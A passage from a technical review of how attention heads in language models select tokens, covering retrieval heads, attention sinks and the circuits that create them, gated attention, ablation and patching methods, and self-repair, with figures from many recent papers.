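2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% or 97.5% of this averaged attention, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds $\log \beta$ to the attention scores of the selected tokens, in every head of the model, and then runs the model in full to get the next token.

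Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding $\log \beta$ to a selected token's score multiplies its weight by $\beta$ relative to every unselected token. If the selected tokens receive 30% of a head's attention and $\beta$ is 2, their share rises to $0.6/(0.6+0.7)$, or about 46%.

With 128K-token inputs, DySCO improved Qwen3-8B by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of reasoning questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER, which asks whether claims about a book are true. The model also gained 3.5 points on a test of finding the right turn in a long conversation, but DySCO had been tuned using that test.

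A control experiment suggests that head selection accounts for only part of DySCO's benefit. On LongBench v2 with 64K tokens, the score was 43.4 without DySCO, 47.0 when randomly chosen heads guided it and 51.2 when query-focused heads did, so random heads gave nearly half the gain. On the path task at 16K tokens, random heads raised the score only from 19 to 20, while query-focused heads raised it to 33. At 32K tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 1 to 2. The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each new token, although this is a small part of the total when the input is long and the answer is short.

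Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, asked whether a model retrieves better with many narrow heads or a few wide ones. They trained models from scratch with the same number of attention parameters, divided among heads with 128, 256 or 512 entries per query and key. They then averaged scores on RULER, a set of 13 mostly retrieval-based tasks, over lengths from 4K to 256K tokens:

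| Model size | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters (mean of three runs) | 31.3 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| 3 billion parameters (one run) | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |

Wider heads had little effect on how well the models predicted text in general or on the number of retrieval heads. In the smaller models, ordered from narrowest to widest heads, an average of 7.0 of 96, 8.3 of 48 and 6.3 of 24 heads with access to the full text had a retrieval score of at least 0.1. Retrieval heads therefore made up 7% of these heads in the models with the narrowest heads and 26% in those with the widest.

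The extra width seems to matter most for deciding where to attend. Among models with eight heads per layer, those with wide queries and keys but narrow values scored 37.8, while those with narrow queries and keys but wide values scored 31.3, the same as the ordinary narrow models. The advantage of wide heads also remained when the researchers froze $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ during the long-text stage of training, which improved the widest models by 7.35 points and left the narrowest unchanged. Tokui and colleagues conclude that the embeddings and MLPs adapt better to wide heads, perhaps by writing information that the heads can use.

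The averages make these results look more certain than they are. Scores for the smallest width ranged from 25.5 to 40.1 across three runs, and the best of these runs scored higher than the worst run with the largest width (35.6). The 3-billion-parameter models had only one run each, and wider heads didn't score higher on every task.

### A spectral shortlist before the screen

All of these screens start from a hypothesis about where heads should attend. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, proposes a way to shortlist heads before choosing one. The method collects a head's output at the query token on about 2,000 prompts and measures how many directions those outputs vary along. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, which measure its size along each direction, the participation ratio is

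$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

A head that writes the same vector for every prompt has a ratio of 1, and a head whose outputs spread evenly over 20 directions has a ratio of 20. Xu adds up this ratio over training to rank the heads. In the second step, Xu screens for heads with a specific attention pattern. In the third, Xu disables the candidates and compares the damage with that from disabling other heads in the same layers.

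The most detailed test used a model with 51 million parameters, trained on simple stories with occasional passages that gave a secret codeword and later asked for it. In one training run, four heads in the first layer stood out, with participation ratios that rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25 as the model learned the task. When the model had to give the codeword, these heads attended to the position where it first appeared (the "key position") 42, 43, 76 and 95 times as strongly as the baseline. The other heads in the layer attended to it between 2 and 18 times as strongly as the baseline. Disabling the four heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling four others in the same layer had no effect.

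These ratios can be high even when most of a head's attention goes elsewhere. The four heads put only 14–27% of their attention on the codeword. Xu defines the baseline as uniform attention, $1/(T-k)$ for $T$ tokens of which $k$ are targets. However, the paper reports a ratio of 98 million for a head in another model, on sequences of 256 tokens, where that formula can't give more than 255. The baseline must in practice be the head's average attention to the other tokens. On that reading, the paper's usual threshold of 50 corresponds to a weight of about 0.16 on a single target in a 256-token sequence, but only about 0.02 in a sequence ten times as long.

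The shortlist also depends on the training run. Xu trained the same model six times with different random seeds, and the method picked different heads each time, mostly in the later layers. It can miss heads that matter. In a second run, it didn't pick the same four first-layer heads, but disabling them cut accuracy from 53% to 25%. The spectral ranking also misses relevant heads in larger models. In Pythia 410M, an open model, 11 heads passed the attention threshold for induction, but only three ranked in the spectral top 30. Disabling the top six spectral heads lowered accuracy on an induction test from 3.7% to 2.1%, while disabling all 11 lowered it to zero. In such models the attention screen has to cover every head, and the spectral ranking adds little.

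### Arbitrary thresholds

No natural gap separates retrieval heads from the rest, so their number depends on the cut-off. Wu and colleagues used a retrieval score of 0.1, Ma and Okazaki lowered this to 0.05 for two of their three model families, and *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses 0.01. Other researchers take a fixed share of the heads. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) uses the top 5% because disabling the top 1% left much of the model's retrieval ability intact and disabling the top 10% made the model repeat itself.

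The right cut-off also varies between models. Xu removed nearly all of one model's induction ability by disabling two heads, but had to disable between six and eleven to do the same in another model of similar size.

An average score also doesn't show when a head is active. A score of 0.1 could come from a head that copies whole needles in a tenth of the tests or from one that copies a tenth of every needle. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore applied the copying rule separately to each token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met the rule at each step, but 238 different heads met it at least once. Disabling the heads that were active at each step did far more harm than disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list.

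Lin and colleagues' own results imply that a fixed list of 100 heads includes nearly all the active ones, although they conclude that even a longer list leaves most of them out. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, and found an overlap of 0.124 for the list of 100. With only 13 active heads, the highest possible value is about 0.13, so on average at least 12 of the 13 were on the list. A generous threshold therefore catches nearly all the heads that copy, but it doesn't show which of them matter for a given token.

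### Heads that fit only one dataset

Zhang and colleagues scored heads on three separate samples of 128 questions from the same dataset, and any two samples shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads. Changing the dataset or the scoring rule can change the list much more. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads in Llama-3.1-8B by a different rule, and its top eight include none of the top eight from needle tests and only three of the top eight query-focused heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), two scoring rules based on needle tests agree on only 22% of the retrieval heads in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model.

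Artificial test data can still be useful if it resembles the real task. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compares retrieval scores on real tasks and their synthetic versions, and finds similarities above 0.66, except where the synthetic version used only symbols. Scores on different real tasks were sometimes much less similar. For example, answering questions and citing sources for a summary relied on rather different heads. It is therefore safest to screen on prompts close to the behaviour under study and then check the candidates on a second dataset.

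### Attention without effect

A head can attend to exactly the right words and contribute nothing to the answer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a text that links Yuki to the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but passes on nothing that favours "Yuki". Another puts only 0.08 there but raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3, so a screen based on attention would pick the wrong head.

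Their score, LOCOS, measures how much a head's reading of token $j$ directly raises the logit of the correct answer $y$:

$$\phi_{ij} = u_y^\top \left(A_{ij}\, W_O v_j\right)$$

Here $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $y$. The researchers add up these contributions over the needle and subtract the average contribution from other text of the same length. They tested the score on questions whose answers require understanding the needle rather than copying it. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the answer score from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 copying heads reduced it to 0.292.

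Much of that difference came from dropping the copying rule. When the researchers replaced $\phi_{ij}$ with the plain attention weight and kept everything else the same, disabling the top 50 heads reduced the score to 0.148. In two of the six models, attention alone worked about as well as LOCOS, and in Gemma-3-27B it worked better. Disabling 20 heads in that model reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

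LOCOS can also miss heads because it counts only what a head contributes directly to the output. A head that finds the right passage and passes the information to a later head may score close to zero. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten LOCOS heads were also in the top ten when Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, which captures such indirect effects.

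## Setting aside attention that goes to the first token by default

Attention sinks can take up much of a model's attention. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. Anyone who screens heads by where they attend has to separate this default attention from attention to content.

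### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

A head's attention weights sum to one at every query token, even when the text contains nothing relevant to that token. An induction head, for example, finds no match when the current token appears for the first time. If all its scores were equally low, the softmax would spread the weight evenly, and the head would add an average of unrelated values to the residual stream.

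An attention sink lets a head add almost nothing when no other token matches its query. Suppose the first token scores 8 before the softmax and has a value vector close to zero, while 100 other tokens score 0. The first token then gets 97% of the weight, and the head adds almost nothing. If one of the other tokens matches the query and scores 11 instead, it gets 95% and the sink drops to 5%. A token therefore has to score about as high as the sink before the head passes on much of that token's information.

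Models seem to need a sink because they have to make predictions throughout a text. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained tiny eight-layer models to find a value hidden in a sequence of 96 symbols. The first token received an average of 31.6% of the attention when training also rewarded predicting every next symbol, compared with 4.9% when training rewarded only the final answer. However, the three runs with full prediction varied widely (8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5%), and none of these models learned the retrieval task well.

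Predictions early in a text seem to matter most for forming sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that 46.0% of heads had a sink under ordinary training. That share fell to 13.0% when they ignored prediction errors in the first 1,024 positions, and to 8.0% when they also lengthened the texts to keep the number of scored positions the same, so the drop doesn't come from having fewer predictions to learn from. Their explanation is that a sink lets a head ignore distant text when only nearby words are useful.

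### How a sink distorts attention maps

A sink makes the first token look important, but it also distorts the weights of the other tokens. Suppose one head puts 0.90 of its weight on the sink, 0.08 on the right answer and 0.02 on everything else, while another puts 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 on the same three. The second head attends more to the answer, but without the sink, the answer gets 80% of the first head's remaining weight and only 38% of the second's, so the first head is much more selective. The copying rule behind the retrieval score has a similar problem, since a head with 0.50 on the sink and 0.45 on the correct word in the needle gets no credit.

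The sink can also be a word that matters. Many models, including Llama and Mistral, put a special start token before every text, and this token becomes the sink. Qwen and Pythia models don't, so the first word of the prompt becomes the sink instead. Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item first in a text in seven Llama and Qwen models, and at least 98% of the items developed the oversized internal vector that usually accompanies a sink. In a prompt such as "plum, hammer. Find the fruit", a head may therefore attend to "plum" because it comes first. Full stops, line breaks and common words such as "and" can also be sinks.

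Comparisons between short and long prompts also depend on how the sink is measured. In Rizwan and colleagues' ordinary model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but rose from about 30 times to 97 times what it would get if attention were split evenly.

### The position-zero circuit

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama models create a sink at the first position (position zero). The circuit relies on the causal mask and works for almost any token.

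It starts with the first token attending only to itself, so each head in the first layer simply passes on that token's own value. Every later token gets a mixture of values, which partly cancel. Peng and colleagues model this with value vectors of length 1 that share a common direction to a degree $\alpha$. If a token gives weight $p_j$ to token $j$, the expected squared length of the mixture is

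$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_j p_j v_j \Big\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

For the first token, the sum of squares is 1, so the length is 1. For a token that attends evenly to ten tokens, the sum is 0.1, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the length is only 0.57. In Llama-3.1-8B without its start token, the measured length of the first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.82 at position 1, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64. The drop from position 0 to position 1 is small, so length alone barely separates the first two tokens. The first token's output also keeps a more consistent direction, because nothing else is mixed into it. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this account, in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was prevented from attending to earlier tokens.

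Early MLPs then amplify this signal. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer responds strongly to one particular direction $s$ in its normalised input $h$. For a few entries $k$ of the residual stream, its output is roughly

$$\text{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is very large. Doubling the input's alignment with $s$ quadruples the output. The first token's vector aligns with $s$ and most others don't, so the MLP writes enormous numbers into a few entries at that position. These are called massive activations. Later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these entries, so the large values persist until a layer near the end cancels them.

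Layer normalisation makes this large vector nearly the same for every first token. If a vector has 4,096 entries, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1, normalisation shrinks the two large entries to about 45 and the rest to about 0.05, whereas it would leave an ordinary vector with entries around 1 as it is. The normalised vector also changes little during training, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

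Finally, each head's $W_K$ maps this nearly constant vector to a nearly constant key. In heads with a sink, most queries lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so the first token gets a high score on almost any text. In other heads the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and no sink forms.

Llama 2 7B produces its massive activations in the second layer, but Qwen3-8B does so only in the seventh, so Peng and colleagues' description of the circuit as two layers deep doesn't fit every model. A sink can also form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues added an extra normalisation step after each attention and MLP block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the share of heads with a sink almost unchanged, at 44.7%. Looking for oversized vectors can therefore miss a sink, so it is better to measure the attention itself.

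### Removing the start token

If the circuit depends only on position, the sink should still appear without the special start token. Peng and colleagues tested this by measuring the sink rate, the percentage of heads that give the first token a weight above 0.3.

| Model and layers | With start token | Without start token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 93.69 | 89.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from the third layer on | 95.39 | 95.35 |
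| Mistral-7B-v0.3, all layers | 87.45 | 1.87 |

In Llama, only the first two layers depended on the start token. By the third, the model had turned whichever token came first into a sink. In Mistral, the sink depended almost entirely on the start token's embedding. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention during training. The first token soon falls outside the window, so training does little to encourage a sink based on position. But they didn't train matched models with and without a window, so another difference between the two families could be responsible.

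Whether the software adds a start token can therefore change nearly every attention map in Mistral. Runs with and without it aren't comparable, even if the visible prompt is the same.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and its heads add a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that its sink comes from these two parts working together. With the bias, the attention score includes the term

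$$\Delta_j = \frac{b_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This term depends on the key token but not on the query token, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ equally for every query.

The first token gets an unusually large boost. GPT-2's first MLP transforms the position vector $p_1$ into a signal close to $p_1 + \text{MLP}(p_1)$, which has three very large entries. In most layers, $W_K$ maps those entries to a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The transformed signals for other positions tend to point away from the query bias.

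The researchers tested each part on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token, excluding the first three layers and the last layer.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
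| Swap the transformed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their original position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the start token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Disconnect the three large entries from $W_K$ | 0.367 |
| Disconnect three random entries from $W_K$ | 0.563 |

The position of the start token determined the sink, regardless of the token's identity. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the MLP's version of the position signal, not to the original vector. With even attention, tokens in the second half would give the first token about 0.034 of their attention, so swapping the transformed signals removed its advantage completely. The measure covers only the first position, but the researchers report that transplanting the signal moves the sink to the position that receives it.

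After the query bias was removed, the first token still received an attention weight of 0.251, about seven times an even share, so other parts of the model must contribute. The study covers only the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

The same circuit can't explain sinks in every model. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases, without MLPs or without position encodings also develop sinks. Sun and colleagues still found sinks when they replaced every MLP with extra attention layers, which raised the share of heads with a sink to 73.9%. An intervention that removes the sink from one model may therefore do nothing in another.

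### Is the sink useful?

On one view, a sink is a way to switch a head off when it has nothing to contribute. Gated attention provides a direct test, because it gives the model another way to do this. In Qiu and colleagues' best design, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of a head's output, based on the query token's vector, and multiplies the entry by it:

$$\text{out}'_i = \text{out}_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_i)$$

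Here $\text{out}_i$ is the head's weighted average of values before $W_O$, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing, wherever it attends.

Adding the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average peak activation from 1,053 to 94. The model's perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. When the researchers limited the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, the first token's share was still 45.1%, but perplexity fell to 5.90. Nearly half of the perplexity improvement therefore didn't depend on removing the attention sink.

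Sun and colleagues' results also favour the off-switch view. Adding a separate gate to each head reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% when the gate depended on the current content of the residual stream, but only to 41.3% when the gate was fixed and 41.1% when it depended on position. The sink therefore seems to act as a switch that responds to the text. Rizwan and colleagues found no clear effect from gating in their tiny models, but their gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

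A model trained without a gate may still need its sink. Rizwan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues deleted the first tokens from a model's memory during a long text. Prediction errors rose sharply, and keeping four initial tokens fixed the problem. But sinks may make models harder to adapt to longer texts. On the RULER retrieval tasks, Qiu and colleagues' models with and without gates did about equally well at 32K tokens, the length they were trained on. After an adjustment to extend the models' context to 128K tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7.

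Peng and colleagues argue that the sink itself helps, and that models learn better if it forms earlier. They trained models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and tried two ways of making the sink form earlier. One reserves 16 entries of the residual stream for the first token and sets them to zero for all other tokens. The other stops training the model to make a prediction at the start token. Both raised average scores on six standard tests at all three learning rates. At the middle rate, the ordinary model scored 53.4, the model with reserved entries 55.4, and the one without the start-token prediction 53.9.

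These results are weak evidence that the sink caused the gains. Gated models with almost no sink also scored 55.4 at that learning rate. Dropping the start-token prediction raised scores at two learning rates even though it lowered the sink rate, and the best of the three ordinary models had the weakest sink. With five times as much training data, the advantage nearly disappeared. At the end of training, the ordinary and gated models both scored 61.6, the one without the start-token prediction scored 61.2, and the version with reserved entries scored either 61.1 or 61.9, depending on how many entries it reserved. These scores don't support Peng and colleagues' claim that their methods are consistently better in this setting. The simplest explanation is that models benefit from a reliable way to switch heads off, and a sink is one of several that work.

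*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token, which normally holds no information about the prompt, attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, without retraining the model. In four models that handle images and text, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Later tokens also attended less to the first token and more to the rest of the prompt. After such a change, attention to the first token may carry information about the prompt, so it would be wrong to discard it.

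### When a head on the sink is inactive

A head with most of its weight on the sink contributes little only if the sink's value vector is small and the remaining weight doesn't fall on tokens with very large values. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the heads identified as inactive to zero, then found how many heads they could disable while keeping MMLU accuracy within one percentage point of the original.

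Selecting heads by their attention to the first token allowed the researchers to disable an average of 4.6% of heads, compared with 12.2% for the best other method for each model. This comparison favours the alternatives because it sets one rule against the best of eleven. However, a single rule, which selects heads whose average output is small compared with other heads in the same layer, was the best in eight of the 14 models. In one OLMo-2 model, this output rule allowed them to disable 19.5% of heads, compared with 1.5% for the attention rule. The attention rule worked slightly better in two Llama and Qwen models and one larger Qwen model.

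The attention rule was also less stable across datasets. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2, the researchers needed a first-token attention threshold of 0.08 on MMLU but 0.27 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The thresholds for relative output size were 0.46 and 0.44.

### Measuring and reporting the sink

The best first step is to find which tokens receive heavy attention on many unrelated prompts, with the start token included or omitted as it was in training. This also finds sinks on punctuation. A model with a built-in alternative to the first token still needs checking. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head a learned sink that corresponds to no token, but in several heads the first token still received much of the attention, and the final model left the feature out.

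A general measurement averages the weight on the first token over all later query tokens. The first token's attention to itself is always 1, so including it would inflate the result. Ran-Milo and colleagues used only the second half of each text, because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. Layers with sliding windows need separate averages.

Published figures often measure different things. Qiu and colleagues' 46.7% is a share of attention, while Sun and colleagues' 46.0% is a share of heads. A share of heads also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a head. In one of Peng and colleagues' models, 33% of heads gave the first token a weight above 0.3, but only 12% gave it more than 0.4.

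To remove the sink from an attention map, divide each remaining weight by the total that the sink leaves over. If the sink is token 1, this gives

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}$$

The adjusted weights are those the softmax would produce if the sink were masked out, so the ratios between the other tokens' weights stay the same. Both versions belong in a report because the original weights determine how much the head passes on from each token, while the adjusted ones show how it divides its remaining attention among the other tokens. The adjusted weights can mislead on their own. If a head puts 0.99 of its attention on the sink and 0.008 on the right answer, the answer's adjusted weight is 0.8, although the head passes on almost nothing from it.

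For this reason, the size of the head's output at the query token should be reported with the two weights. If the sink has most of the weight and the output is small compared with those of other heads in the layer, the head can be treated as inactive for that token. Some ablation experiments create this state by forcing a head to attend to the first token. If the output is large despite the sink, the head should remain a candidate.

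A head that is inactive at one token may still matter at another, or in another kind of text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of disabling a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or the code-sharing site GitHub. The search should therefore exclude a head only if it is inactive at the tokens where the behaviour under study occurs.

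## Testing which heads cause the selection

An attention map shows where a head attends, but the model's answer may not depend on that attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. The forbidden word received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over heads, so a difference in one important head might not show up. Attention maps of individual heads can also mislead. In a transformer for tabular data, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found two first-layer heads with equally concentrated attention, but only one had a large effect when disabled.

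### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

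The attention weights did not reliably match another measure of importance, and changing them did not reliably change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged 0.37, so the two measures ordered about 68% of word pairs the same way. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". The researchers found that weights mainly on "was" gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. The correlation was higher, about 0.65, in simpler models that processed each word separately. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" already contains information about the words around it, which may be why attending to "was" gave the same prediction. Vectors in the later layers of a transformer also contain information about other words.

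In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so weights constructed by hand for one review aren't an alternative the model could have produced. They also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

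Their experiments partly support this. On a news classification task, making the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling weights on such a task reveals little, because attention hardly affects the model's performance there. They also trained models to make the usual predictions while attending to different words. They then used the attention weights from the ordinary and alternative models to guide a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the ordinary weights do contain information about which words matter. On one medical task, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

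*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate settled nothing, and much of it concerns what should count as an explanation. Still, both sides set a useful standard for causal tests. Changing what a head attends to should change the output, and the new attention pattern should be one the model could have produced itself.

### Patching, ablation and knockout

Activation patching comes close to this standard because the copied value comes from a real run on another prompt. The literature also calls it causal tracing, causal mediation analysis or interchange intervention, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) notes. What it can show depends on which value the researcher copies:

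| Value copied into a head | What changes | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the last token | Where the last token reads | The query carries what the head seeks |
| Key at an earlier token | How well that token matches | The key carries what the head matches |
| The head's output | Everything the head passes on | The head matters, through its attention or its values |

The direction of copying also matters. Suppose one prompt contains the information needed for an answer and another doesn't. According to *reward-lens* (2026), copying a component's value from the uninformative run into the informative one tests whether the component is necessary, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient. A head can be sufficient but not necessary if another head does the same job, or necessary but not sufficient if the model also needs another head.

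Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many texts (mean ablation), or its output on an unrelated text (resample ablation). Zeros are the least natural choice because later layers may never have received such an input in training.

Attention knockout is more specific because it blocks the head from reading certain tokens but leaves the values unchanged. Forcing all of a head's attention onto the start token often suppresses its output, because that token is usually an attention sink. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead spreads the attention evenly over all permitted tokens. The head can then no longer select anything, but it still passes on an average of the text. In a list of four items, that average includes a good deal of the right one.

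### Self-repair

Ablating an important head sometimes changes little because later components compensate. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the logit gap between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

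*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same behaviour between whole attention layers. It asks whether the component responsible for the output is then the one that acts in the intact model or the one that takes over.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common this is on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by that amount, so they define

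$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced by an unrelated output and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many late heads in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

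Some of this repair needs no backup component at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no attention or MLP block after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

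Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. Another reason to distrust zero ablation is that, for one head they studied closely, it shrank the stream on every token where the head mattered most, while resample ablation did so on 91% of those tokens.

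They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one simple mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the compensating components were active all along. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from $\lambda = 1$, its normal value, through $\lambda = 0$, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to $\lambda = -1$, its value on the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

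$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means the component normally counteracts the signal and stops doing so when the signal disappears. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two other values reasonably well.

This account can explain heads that seem dormant. With $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed, so in an ablation experiment it would look like a backup that had just switched on. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the name circuit responded linearly to the signal, all with negative slopes. Their results also suggest that comparing effect sizes across types of ablation is risky, because zero,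 mean and resample ablation each move the signal to a different, uncontrolled value of $\lambda$. However, the linear rule held only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, and most of the evidence comes from a single task.

Ablating heads one at a time can miss both the main heads and their backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the heads already known to matter, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The result was specific to the circuit, since the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance, when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

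### Filter heads in Llama-70B

Sen Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty with the heads that pick out a matching item from a list. Copying one head's "find the fruit" query into a "find the vehicle" prompt usually had too little effect to change the answer from "truck" to "peach". The most influential head, number 19 in layer 35, raised the logit of the expected item by 3.55 on its own. The next raised it by 1.35, and most of the other heads later identified as selecting matching items raised it by less than 0.15.

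The researchers therefore searched for a set of heads that works together. They gave every head $h$ in the model a switch $m_h$, which determines whether the head receives the source query or keeps its own:

$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{src}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{dest}}$$

They then trained the switches on 1,024 examples, leaving the model itself unchanged, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}(c_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \neq c_{\text{targ}}} \text{logit}(c) + \lambda \sum_h |m_h|$$

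Here $c_{\text{targ}}$ is the item that should be selected, "peach" in the example, and $n$ is the number of items in the list. The last term penalises every head that is switched on, so the search keeps only heads whose benefit outweighs the penalty. If $\lambda$ is too small, irrelevant heads remain, and if it is too large, useful ones are removed. At the best value, 0.02, the search kept 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total and mostly in the middle layers. They worked better than 79 heads chosen by their attention or by their individual patching effects.

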